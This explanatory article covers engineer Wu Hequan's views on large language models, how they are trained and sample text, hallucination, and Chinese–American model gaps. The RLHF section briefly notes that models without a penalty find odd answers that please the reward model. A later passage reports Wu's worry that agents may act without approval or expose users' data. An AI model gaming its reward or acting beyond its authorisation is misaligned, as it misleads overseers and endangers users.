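# Wu Hequan on ChatGPT and large language models in 2023

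## Wu Hequan and how he explained large language models

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who spent most of his career on digital and optical transmission, which sends calls and data through glass fibre as pulses of light. He was elected to the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1999 and was one of its vice presidents from 2002 to 2010. He is also a former president of the Internet Society of China, the national internet industry association. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he was among the senior Chinese engineers who discussed large language models, the neural networks behind such chatbots, in their speeches.

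Wu came to the subject as a network engineer, not a builder of language models. A page of dedications in the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review* (Wu and Han, 2020) describes him as a communications expert and an adviser to China Information Communication Technologies Group, a state-owned maker of network equipment. In 2023 he also chaired the Future Mobile Communications Forum, an industry body. The advisory post is relevant because much of what he said about AI ended with an argument for better networks.

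Wu gets much of his attention because he is an academician (院士), an elected member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is the highest title most Chinese scientists and engineers can hope for. Both academies also advise the state. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the Academy of Sciences as a research institution that doubles as a consultancy on science policy. Newspapers report what academicians say at conferences as news. China Daily's *Experts* (2024) opened with remarks the computer scientist Zheng Weimin made at a Beijing forum on large models that December, and the Academy of Engineering, of which he is a member, republished the article on its English website.

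An academician has not necessarily worked on language models, and those who talk about them tend to see them through their own field, which for Wu is networks. Zheng works on very large computers. At a big data expo in Guiyang in May 2023, he credited ChatGPT with progress in data cleaning, feedback from human labellers and the engineering of the whole system, then devoted his talk to the engineering, as Xie and Zhang (2023) reported in the *Guiyang Daily*. Zhang Shoulin (2026) reported in *中国工程院院士邓中翰* that Deng Zhonghan, who designs chips, blamed the models' false answers on their reliance on statistics and next-token prediction, and proposed a remedy that runs on his own team's chips.

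### The speeches of 2023

A search under Wu's Chinese name found two dated speeches from 2023, and only the later one gives his views on large models. The search found no speech or interview from that year on ChatGPT itself. There may well be more in the archives of the Academy, the Internet Society and the telecommunications press.

In March, Wu gave a keynote at the opening of the Global 6G Technology Conference on what future devices would demand of sixth-generation mobile networks. Liu Jing (2023) covered it in the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* on 31 March. Wu expected smartphones and small modules built into machines to remain the main 6G devices. He thought virtual reality headsets were not yet good enough for their applications to justify building the network. He granted that holographic projection would create demand for 6G, because it would need so much capacity that the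 work would have to move from the phone to the cloud, but he doubted it would be a "killer application". The same newspaper page has a column on ChatGPT's security risks, apparently by another journalist, Song Jing. People who search for Wu's name together with ChatGPT are likely to find that page and could easily attribute Song's opinions to him.

In the March speech, Wu took a fashionable application and asked what hardware people would have to hold or wear, and then how much traffic it would put on the network. He approached large models in much the same way six months later.

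That was at the 2023 high-level forum on the development of China's information and communications industry, organised by the China Association of Communications Enterprises. The only account located is a short article on the news site Huanqiu, *专家称数字经济驱动新型数字基础设施建设* (2023), published on 21 September, soon after the forum opened. The other speakers it covers suggest an audience of people who run, supply or plan networks. Li Zhengmao, who chaired a broadband industry association, urged telecom operators to use their connections and data to get an early position in large models. Wang Zhiqin, vice president of a government-affiliated telecommunications research institute, called for faster building of infrastructure.

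Wu's title promised a survey of where network technology was heading, and its subtitle named four things that would drive it: big bandwidth, big connections, big platforms and big models. The slogan works better in Chinese, where "large model" (大模型) begins with the same character as the other three. He then assigned each technology a stage of life:

- The internet had entered a period led by IPv6+, the Chinese industry's name for the newer internet addressing system with extra functions for steering traffic.
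- Fixed fibre networks were in the growth period of their fifth generation.
- Mobile networks were starting a new cycle with 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of 5G.
- The industrial internet, which connects factory machines, had reached a hard stretch.
- The merging of cloud computing with networks was in its adolescence.
- AI was in transition towards general AI.

In the last item, as Huanqiu printed it, the phrase about a transition grammatically applies to the industrial internet. By far the most likely explanation is that the subject, "artificial intelligence", was dropped, because every other item pairs one technology with one stage. The printed term is also slightly odd. Artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is usually 通用人工智能 in Chinese. Huanqiu printed 通用式人工智能, "general-style" AI, which could equally mean a model that handles many kinds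 of task without matching people at most of them, a much weaker prediction.

He then described what networks would need before large models and other technologies could be useful. Operators would first move network functions from dedicated boxes into software on ordinary servers, with central programs controlling the routes that data takes. Next, they would coordinate networks with cloud data centres and use IPv6+ to improve the software-managed links between a company's sites. Finally, they would integrate computing with the network, treating scattered data centres as a shared pool of processing power and sending each job wherever there is room.

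The September speech presents large models as part of an infrastructure plan. As reported, it does not explain how a model produces a sentence, but the Chinese research literature of the same year does.

### How a language model learns and writes

The term "large model" was used loosely in 2023. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, noted that writers could not agree on a definition, and counted both language models and models that also handle images as large models. The discussion below concerns language models like ChatGPT.

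A large language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single Chinese characters or short strings of them. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. Common strings have their own entries, but the software splits a rare name into several tokens. Chinese speakers long used the English word "token". In 2026 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave the official translation as 词元, roughly "word unit", according to NetEase's *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026).

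**Pretraining.** The model then works through an enormous body of text. At each position, it predicts the next token by giving every token on the list a probability. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If that probability was 0.84, the penalty is about 0.17. If it was 0.04, the penalty is about 3.2. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this across the whole training corpus.

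Learning to predict the next word can produce something like knowledge. GAIR's *预训练* (2025), a set of slides for a Chinese university course on language models, illustrates this with texts that stop before the last word. The first is "The capital of China is", which takes one fact to complete. In another, a girl invites a friend to her birthday, which falls on "the day after tomorrow's three-days-ago's day-after-tomorrow", and the student has to say when the friend should come. The answer is tomorrow, because the phrase moves two days forward, three back and two forward again. A third is a detective story of several thousand characters that stops at "the murderer is", and the last is a long multiplication. To get better at completing such texts, a model has to learn something that functions like knowledge of facts, calendars, plots and arithmetic, because nothing else will reduce its prediction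 error. It may not learn these well, and training rewards a plausible guess as much as a true statement if the two look alike in the corpus.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To turn the model into an assistant, developers collect examples of requests with good answers, many of them written by people, and train it further on those. This step, called fine-tuning, uses the same penalty as pretraining but different text, and far less of it.

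The *Twenty-First Century* essay singles out reinforcement learning from human feedback as what ChatGPT added to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Zhang Xi, Yang Xiaoshan and Xu Changsheng (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, count it as one of the chatbot's three key techniques, along with pretraining and in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from instructions or examples in the user's message. Liu Xuebo, Hu Baotian and colleagues (2023), in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, treat aligning models with human preferences as a research area of its own.

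It goes roughly as follows. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that the differences between scores match those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that people should choose A about 88 times in 100. The reward model can now stand in for the human judges, who are slow and expensive. The language model writes a great many further answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the language model's parameters towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a second quantity from the reward, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after fine-tuning.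 Without that brake the model tends to find odd answers that please the reward model and nobody else. Even with it, the score measures what the judges liked, and judges can like a confident mistake.

Chinese companies used the same methods. According to Huanqiu's account of a talk by Baidu's Wang Haifeng, the search company built its chatbot using steps that included pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, human feedback and a system that looks up relevant material.

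**Generation.** When a user sends a message, the trained model reads all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token on its list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end or when it reaches a length limit.

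This example shows the effect of T, using invented numbers that do not come from Wu. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of China is" and only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| located | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Nanjing | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At T = 1, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72. They add up to 64.7, so the probability of "Beijing" is 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84. At T = 2, the scores are first halved to 2, 1 and 0.5, the exponentials become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and the probability of "Beijing" drops to 0.63. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. The odds between two tokens are exp((z_i − z_j)/T), which is 7.4 for the first two at T = 1 and 2.7 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token is chosen every time.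 As T grows very large, all three probabilities approach one third.

Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If every step looked like the middle column, the model would pick the most likely token at all ten steps of a ten-token run only about 18 times in 100. Zhang Bo, a veteran AI researcher and member of the Academy of Sciences, described two weaknesses of ChatGPT at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023. He said that its results are uncertain and that it keeps making mistakes after being corrected. Wenhui Bao's *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙* (2023) reported that he had asked ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua University's school song and got made-up lyrics. He typed in the correct words, asked again on several later occasions, and still got nonsense. The uncertainty comes at least partly from the random draw. A user's correction becomes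 part of the text that the model processes in that conversation, but it does not alter the parameters, and a new conversation starts without it.

### Where a network engineer's account departs from the mechanism

Compared with all this, Wu's September speech simplifies mostly by leaving things out. It also groups large models with bandwidth, connections and platforms, which are infrastructure that carriers and cloud companies sell. A language model is a set of learned parameters that runs on such infrastructure. More bandwidth does not make its answers more accurate, though someone who knew only the slogan might think it does.

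The link between models and networks is still real, and it is strongest in training. In the Guiyang talk, Zheng described three ways of spreading the work over many processors, all of which produce network traffic. In data parallelism, each group of processors holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups then combine their corrections to the model. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 350 gigabytes, which would take 28 seconds to send over a single link of 100 gigabits per second. Model parallelism splits the parameters among the processors, which then pass intermediate results to one another. Expert parallelism, used for models made of many specialised sub-networks, sends each token to the processors that hold the sub-networks it needs. According to Xie and Zhang, Zheng reported that a mixture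 of data and expert parallelism, fitted to the machine's wiring, ran up to 1.6 times as fast as other strategies.

But those connections are inside one computing centre. The technologies in Wu's September list mostly concern long-distance networks between centres, companies and homes. These networks let a firm rent processing power in another province and send the answers back to the user, but they matter much less to the training run.

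His later figures show where the network view can mislead. In a keynote at the China Internet Conference on 23 July 2025, covered by China Electronics News (2025), Wu said that AI had accounted for 48% of the growth in internet traffic between 2021 and 2024. He also said that China was consuming 10 trillion tokens a day by early 2025, a hundred times as many as a year before. The token figure holds up well. It implies about 100 billion a day in early 2024, and Liu Liehong gave the same number for early 2024 when he spoke in 2026, by which time the daily count had passed 140 trillion.

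Text tokens generate very little network traffic, however. A token takes up about four bytes, so 10 trillion of them come to some 40 terabytes a day, or an average of less than 4 gigabits per second for the whole country. A single modern optical channel carries many times that. Even if the packaging around each token multiplied the load a hundredfold, it would still be a very small share of a national network's traffic. People typing to chatbots cannot account for the 48%, and ChatGPT did not yet exist for part of the period. The figure probably includes video, images and older kinds of AI such as recommendation systems, but the newspaper attributes it only to "statistics". Wu said that systems combining text with other media exchange five to eight times as much data per interaction, and these are a more plausible source of load than text.

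Wu's remark about a transition towards general AI is the closest the September report comes to a judgment on the models themselves, but the report records no argument for it. Zhang Bo had offered one in Shanghai two months earlier, when he called ChatGPT a step towards artificial general intelligence. He reasoned that the program already behaved much as a person does in conversation, and that it could take on many tasks in any field, where earlier systems had managed one task in one restricted field. Wu may have had something similar in mind. The way the models are trained does not settle whether either of them is right. Next-token prediction rewards any skill that helps to predict text, but only testing can show how many skills a model acquires that way, and how reliably.

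## What he thought the models could and could not do

Wu gave his fullest judgment on large models in a 2026 interview with the newspaper China Economic Times. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) printed excerpts in English. He said the models are strong at answering questions and generating documents, but that they rely mainly on statistics to work out the most probable output, lack "genuine perception and understanding of the physical world", and are prone to hallucination. More important, in his view, they struggle with practical assignments in real industrial settings.

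### What changed after 2023

It is hard to say how much of this Wu already believed in 2023. In his two known speeches from that year, he did not credit ChatGPT with a particular ability, predict a use for it or name a fault. In September he listed large models among the things that would drive networks, and Huanqiu's report suggests he thought AI was becoming more general. He may well have worried about hallucination, since it was a common complaint by then. Zhang Bo raised it in Shanghai that July with his story about the Tsinghua school song. In August, Fortune China's *ChatGPT的“幻觉”是否会消失?* (2023) quoted Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who did not think any existing model was free of hallucination, because developers had designed the models to predict the next word.

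Wu's remarks about factories show more continuity. In the March 2023 speech on 6G, as Liu reported it, he said that industrial radio modules must survive heat, interference and vibration and run for years without maintenance. Each factory also has different requirements, which makes the modules too expensive for wide use. Wu was talking about hardware, but industry models have a similar problem. In July, Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said that a general model could solve 70% to 80% of the problems across a hundred scenarios without fully meeting a company's needs in any one of them. Wenhui Bao (2023) reported the remark from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where several companies were launching models for single industries. One of them, Transwarp, had spent three years collecting specialist text for an investment research model.

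Wu's remedy did change. In 2023 he wanted better networks and closer links between networks and data centres. By 2026 he was putting his hopes in AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. He said agents add "closed-loop iteration", in which the agent acts, looks at the result, tries again and remembers what worked, as well as access to tools such as databases and other models. He expected these additions to make agents more reliable on single tasks and stop them repeating mistakes. He also called agents light enough for phones and wearable devices. The software that runs the loop is light enough, but the strongest models behind it generally need a data centre.

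An agent could fix the fault Zhang complained of by saving the correct lyrics of the school song in a file and looking them up the next time somebody asked. But it would also save the wrong lyrics if a user typed those in. Wu said that agents have no effective way to verify what they have learned, so they easily absorb false information and build faulty reasoning on it.

He also worried that agents might make conflicting decisions when they work together, act without approval, or give a hacker a way into a user's apps and private data. He proposed letting agents act freely on simple queries, strictly limiting them where money or privacy is at stake, and widening their authority only as they prove reliable on low-risk work. Users could also ask an agent for a plan and make the final decision themselves. He wanted a log of every decision, tool call and change to memory. Without that record,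 nobody can tell whether a bad result came from the model's training, a tool, a faulty memory or an ambiguous instruction.

### Why prediction produces false statements

Wu's list includes the claims that a system built on statistical prediction will produce false statements and that it does not understand what it is talking about. These claims need different evidence, since the first could be true even if the second is false.

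The case for the first is strong. When a fact appears thousands of times in the training corpus, the true continuation is also the probable one. When it appears once or never, the model may have learned what kind of answer fits but not which answer is correct. In 2023 the American lawyer Steven Schwartz relied on ChatGPT and cited court cases that did not exist. A model trained on many legal documents can imitate the form of a citation well enough to produce a convincing fake.

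Huanqiu, summarising a January 2025 article in *Nature*, listed ambiguities and errors in the training data as common causes of hallucination. It added that models may hallucinate even when the data are accurate, depending largely on how rare a fact is. Amr Awadallah, a co-founder of the American company Vectara, described training as compression, in which the model compresses the relations among trillions of words and later expands them. He said it can reconstruct nearly 98% of what it was trained on but goes wrong on the remaining 2%. The comparison probably matters more than the exact figure, because it suggests that models lose rare facts first, as a compressed photograph loses fine detail.

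Statistics do not fully explain the problem, though. A model that is unsure of a date could write that it does not know. Whether it does so depends partly on what its developers reward. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

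p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Developers can therefore reduce false statements without abandoning prediction, at the cost of more refusals, as long as the model's estimate of its own certainty is any good. The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune China that the problem could not be solved, because the technology does not match its proposed uses. That seems right for a product that must answer everything and never be wrong, and too pessimistic for one that may decline.

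Even a small error rate becomes serious in a long answer. If an answer contains 20 statements, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For 100 statements it is about 37%. Real errors are not independent, since a model that names the wrong person will probably get the career wrong too. But however the errors are related, the chance for 20 statements is between 80%, if no two errors ever occur in the same answer, and 99%, if they always occur together.

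The same arithmetic shows why Wu would expect agents to help. If a database lookup catches and corrects nine out of ten false statements, each statement is right 99.9% of the time, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 98%. The benefit depends entirely on the check, and the chip designer Deng Zhonghan proposed another kind in October 2026. Zhang Shoulin reported that Deng's team wants to put rules about time, space and cause into the computation, with an ordinary processor handling the rules while a graphics chip runs the model. This could block an answer in which a machine starts before anyone has switched it on, but it would do little to stop made-up song lyrics, because they don't violate any physical law.

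Tests support Wu here. Vectara's own work on documents, which Huanqiu also described, found that some chatbots made things up as much as 30% of the time. In 2025 the University of Hong Kong's business school tested 37 Chinese and American models for two kinds of hallucination: statements that conflict with known facts, and answers that depart from the user's instructions or supplied material. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. Models generally did better at sticking to what the user had given them than at getting facts right. This is consistent with how they work, since the instructions are in the model's input, while a rare fact has to come from its parameters. Versions that reason at length before answering also tended to beat the ordinary versions in the same family.

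Some Chinese researchers were less eager to eliminate hallucination. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, defended it in 2024 as a source of creativity. He has a point, because a higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely continuations more often, and a new idea is usually an unlikely continuation. The defence is stronger for advertising, where a copywriter can throw away nineteen bad slogans and keep the twentieth, than for medicine, where a patient who asks about a dose gets one answer and may act on it. Huang's argument supports keeping the variety and adding a filter, but it does not show that false statements are harmless.

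### Whether statistics rule out understanding

Wu's second claim is harder to assess, partly because the excerpts give no argument for it. His reasoning seems to be that the models produce text by statistical computation, that understanding takes more than that, and that the models therefore do not understand. Nearly everyone accepts the first premise, but the second needs a defence.

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, argued in *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* (2023) that human knowledge works like a graph, a network of things joined by relations, such as Beijing being the capital of China. The graph rests on two-valued logic, in which a relation either holds or does not, so people can clearly separate what they know from what they do not. ChatGPT has only learned which tokens tend to follow which. After enough text, it can predict that 不但 ("not only") will lead to 而且 ("but also"), although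 it never studied grammar systematically. In Xu's view, it can at most simulate the human graph statistically, which makes "machine fantasy" very hard to avoid.

Xu is persuasive about the missing line, because a language model has no list of known facts to check before it produces an answer. This partly explains why its false statements sound like its true ones. He is less persuasive about people, who hold many beliefs with partial confidence and are often sure of things that are wrong. Calling a model's understanding a "simulation" also does not necessarily make it unreal. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated addition that gives the right sum has added the numbers, and understanding may be more like addition. Xu still thought that scholars who knew ChatGPT's limits could use it to plan research, provided that an expert wrote the prompts.

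In *ChatGPT等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵* (2024), the linguist Yuan Yulin, of the University of Macau and Peking University, used sentences with ambiguous pronouns to examine ChatGPT's grasp of meaning and common sense. A well-known English example of such a sentence is "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to tell which one "it" refers to.

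Yuan then explained how the network might manage this. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A mechanism called attention then lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. The usual formula for the weight that the current position gives to earlier token i is

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

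Here q is a list of d numbers computed from the current token, and k_i is a similar list computed from token i. Their product q·k_i, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, is large when the earlier token has information relevant to the current position. The network mixes in information from the earlier tokens according to these weights, and a feed-forward network then processes the mixture. Many layers repeat these two steps. If a user asks what was too big, the model can combine what it has learned about "trophy", "suitcase", "fit" and "big" before it predicts the first word of its answer.

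In 2025 Yuan went further and argued that models can rebuild a model of the world from text. This might happen, for example, in a model trained only on written records of chess games. It could predict the first few moves from how popular they are. Twenty moves in, the position is very likely new, and the best way to predict a legal move is to keep track of where the pieces are. Training would therefore reward the model for representing the board, even though nobody had told it to. "Statistical" describes how a model learns and what it outputs, but doesn't specify what it has built inside to produce that output.

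None of this proves that a given model does understand. The famous trophy sentence may appear in the training corpus along with its answer, and a model can pass many tests with shortcuts. In 2023, Zhang Xi and colleagues put a more thorough ability to understand first in their list of generative AI's open problems. Zhang Bo mostly avoided the issue by judging ChatGPT on its behaviour. He could therefore say, in Wenhui Bao's account, that it had shown "sparks" of general intelligence, while complaining that it would not learn from correction. The two observations are compatible because failing to remember a correction is a fault of memory, and a person with severe amnesia can still follow a conversation.

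Calling the models "statistical" does not settle the matter either way, so one has to look at what they get right and wrong. Wu's claim was also narrower than the one Xu and Yuan argued about. He said the models lack understanding of the physical world, and pronouns and chess records are only indirect tests of that.

### Perception and factory work

Wu's description of large models as "essentially language models" is dated now that many of them take images and sound as well as text. But a model that can name the objects in a picture may still fail to identify what is happening in it.

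Qiu Xipeng, who leads a model project at Fudan University, took a position between Wu's and Yuan's in July 2026. According to The Paper's *邱锡鹏：下一代AI缺的不是更多模态，而是理解情境* (2026), he said that models' understanding of the world was still far from sufficient, but that language remained a main route to it. He gave the example of "it's all right" (没关系), which may comfort somebody or hide disappointment. A robot would need the tone of voice, the setting and what had happened earlier to tell which. Qiu thought more input channels would not be enough, and wanted supporting software that turns a messy situation into information a model can use. He compared it with the tools around coding models, which can run a program and see whether it works. His argument is close to Wu's argument for agents.

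Results from factories are harder to judge from outside, because most are published by companies with products to sell. China Electronics News's *2025年值得期待的10个工业大模型* (2025) picked ten promising industrial models. One was from the telecom operator China Unicom, which had worked with a Hangzhou clothing factory on a system that produces a design in three seconds. At a dishwasher factory, a version that analyses video of production helped human inspectors cut the defect rate. The newspaper put the improvement in quality at 50%, which is hard to assess without the earlier defect rate. In the power industry, China Daily's *5G-A bridge to new telecom, industry era* (2025) credited a specialised model called Guangming with breaking a deadlock over code reviews that staff had found "unclear, unmanageable, and unfinishable".

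These cases show that Wu's remark was too broad if he meant that large models are of little use in industry. But producing designs and reviewing code involve images and text, which one would expect the models to handle well, and people still took part in the dishwasher factory's inspections. An undated analysis from Beijing's science and technology commission, *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, found that companies were moving large models from marginal tasks to core ones. It also found that models were hallucinating less but that hallucination was still an obstacle to large-scale deployment, and it rated some applications as only "usable". Wu's word "struggle" describes this fairly, at least where a mistake stops a machine and there is no easy way to catch it first.

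## How far he thought Chinese models trailed American ones

Searches under Wu's Chinese name found no dated statement from 2023 about how far Chinese models trailed American ones, and no estimate of the gap, comparison of particular models or list of causes. He may well have made such a statement, since local and trade newspapers often cover academicians' talks in only a few lines. Huanqiu's report of his September speech includes no comparison with the United States. The proposal in that report for an information industry that China controls itself came from Wang Zhiqin, who spoke at the same forum, not from Wu.

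The closest Wu came to proposing a remedy was his plan to join scattered data centres into a shared pool of computing. Such a pool does little to help train a leading model, because that training has to run inside one centre, and it adds no chips to the country's supply. According to Huanqiu's report, Wu described the plan while discussing the future of networks, not how to catch up with OpenAI.

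### What others said at the time

Other Chinese researchers did give estimates. Liu Xiaojie reported in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (May 2023) that domestic models were one to two generations behind OpenAI's. Qiu Xipeng, whose Fudan group had built the MOSS model, thought Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT as chatbots but fell short as tools for work, and would not catch up for months. Dong Yuxiao of Tsinghua University also described a generational gap in *ChatGLM* (July 2023), a set of slides presenting the university's own models of that name.

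"Generation" is a poor unit of time, though. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, launched ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Being one generation behind GPT-4 could therefore mean a lag of less than four months, while being two behind could mean nearly three years.

Sun Maosong, a senior AI researcher at Tsinghua, gave no figure for the gap, but thought ChatGPT had widened it when it came out. Six months of chasing had narrowed it somewhat, he believed, without any qualitative change, as Jin (2023) reported on 28 July in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*. In December, Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua, said that the top Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and that the gap with GPT-4 was narrowing, according to Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4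 is narrowing* (2023). The following March, Xu Jiuping, a professor at Sichuan University and a member of China's national political advisory body, told Chen Zishuai and Zhang Weilan for *中美人工智能发展各有什么优势* (2024) that the gap was more than a year.

Dou's and Xu's estimates are compatible, though Dou sounds much more optimistic. If Dou was right, the best Chinese models had just reached a level that OpenAI had shown the public 13 months earlier. By the time Xu spoke, GPT-4 was a year old, so a Chinese developer that had not matched it was at least a year behind, even if the gap was narrowing.

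Cheng Yu (2023), in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*, reported a more flattering figure that circulated in June 2023, at least 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters each. The figure came from a report released at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, and China Daily's bilingual edition noted that the count was incomplete.

The count of 79 models shows a good deal about how many organisations were trying but very little about how well they had done. Its threshold of a billion parameters is low, since GPT-3 had 175 billion. Size is also only a rough guide to quality, because a large model trained on too little text wastes much of its capacity. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. The count also doesn't separate distinct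 models from near-copies. Lin Zhijia (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, complained that month that Chinese companies' models were much alike and had reached launch events but not commercial use.

### Why they thought China was behind

Most explanations for the gap began with chips. Yicai Global's *Lack of High-End GPUs Stymies Chinese ChatGPT-Like Bot Developers*, republished by the industry site ijiwei, compared MOSS, built on 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with ChatGPT, which it said used 30,000. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in training. Che Pan, in *Tech war*, cited an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a company might need more than 30,000 A100s to commercialise a GPT model. A commercial service needs chips to answer millions of users as well as to train the model.

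Still, 32 chips are far too few to train a model like GPT-3. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At that rate, 32 chips would need two and a half years, while 1,000 would need about a month. A developer with 32 chips has to build a smaller model or train it on less text, and has time for few failed experiments.

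The American government had banned exports of the A100 to China. In an interview with the news site Guancha, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan, said the export controls covered advanced computing chips and chipmaking from 2022. She said Washington added high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment and software in 2024. Memory speed matters because even a fast processor can spend much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive, especially when a model is generating an answer.

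Xu Jiuping listed data, compute and algorithms as the three core elements of AI. He said American companies had large stores of data, but thought China's huge population gave it a good basis for collecting its own. That seems too hopeful for language models, because they learn subjects like law and chemistry from carefully written text, not from the payment records and short messages that a billion people produce. In *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang (2025) judged Chinese training corpora inadequate in both quantity and quality, and proposed a national platform to build and run them. Developers can partly make up for missing text by training on the same documents again, but each repetition teaches the model less.

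Xu worried most about China's disadvantages in money and talent. He cited 2023 venture investment in AI of $70 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. This gap matters less for a single training run than for the experiments that come before it, for salaries, and for serving users at a loss while a company builds a market for its product. Yicai Global put the cost of training a model like GPT-3 at upwards of $4 million, so $15 billion would pay for more than 3,000 such runs.

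To compare talent, Xu used a 2022 list of the most influential AI scholars, on which the United States had 1,146 of 2,000 places and China had 232. Because the list covers established scholars, it mostly reflects work done years earlier. In *中美正在建设两个不同的人工智能世界* (2026), the journalist Qiu Bing reported that about 38% of top AI researchers in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, while American institutions employed about 59% of the total. By these figures, China was educating a large share of the researchers it needed but losing many of them.

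Zhang Zhihua (2023), a statistician and machine learning researcher at Peking University, wrote in April that people can teach themselves algorithms but learn the engineering of large systems only by working on them, which few can afford to do. He wanted the state to build a public platform with computing power and data so that outsiders could get that experience. He also wanted universities to combine the teaching of computer science and statistics, and to stop training doctoral students mainly to complete projects and publish papers.

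Shared computing was the most popular remedy that year. Chen Yunwen, founder of the software company DataGrand, told Yicai Global that supercomputing centres could solve many smaller firms' problems by renting out their machines. *Game-changer AI gets full support* (Cheng Yu, 2023) reports that in July Zhao Zhiyun, who headed a state institute for scientific information, called computing power a major bottleneck and asked for better coordination of resources. Early in 2024 the central authorities told state-owned enterprises to build computing centres faster, according to China Daily (2024). These measures could help firms that adapt a model to one industry more than the few companies trying to match GPT-4, because those companies needed thousands of the best chips in one place for months.

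That may be why some experts focused on applications instead. China Daily reported that experts at the Beijing forum in December 2024 where Zheng Weimin spoke acknowledged that China had started late on large models, but thought it could overtake the United States in "large models+", meaning their use in finance and other industries. This hope is plausible, but it changes the standard for success from building models to applying them.

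### Why there is no single gap

In 2024, researchers in Hong Kong compared 16 models. HKU Business School's *China-U.S. Competition in Large Language Models* puts American models ahead at the technological frontier and describes Chinese ones as having a different focus. With so many models and kinds of task, the size of any lead depends on how evaluators combine the scores.

Language is a good example. Suppose, using invented scores, that an American model gets 90 on English questions and 78 on Chinese ones, while a Chinese model gets 82 and 84. If the two languages count equally, the American model wins 84 to 83. If English counts for three quarters, it wins by 4.5 points. The Chinese model wins once Chinese counts for more than about 57% of the total. A company in Chengdu and one in Chicago could sensibly buy different models based on the same results.

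Cost can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model charges $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another charges 10 cents and succeeds half the time. If failures are obvious and harmless, the user can try again, and the cheaper model costs an average of 20 cents per success, against $1.25 for the other. But if each failure takes $5 of someone's working time to deal with, the averages become $5.20 for the cheaper model and $2.50 for the expensive one.

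A model is usually called eight months behind when the leading model first reached the same score eight months ago. If the best score is rising by r points a month, a lag of L months corresponds to a gap of about r × L points. So when progress speeds up, a follower can stay eight months behind while the gap in ability grows. When the best scores approach a test's maximum, the gap in points shrinks whether or not the follower has caught up.

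### The gap in 2026

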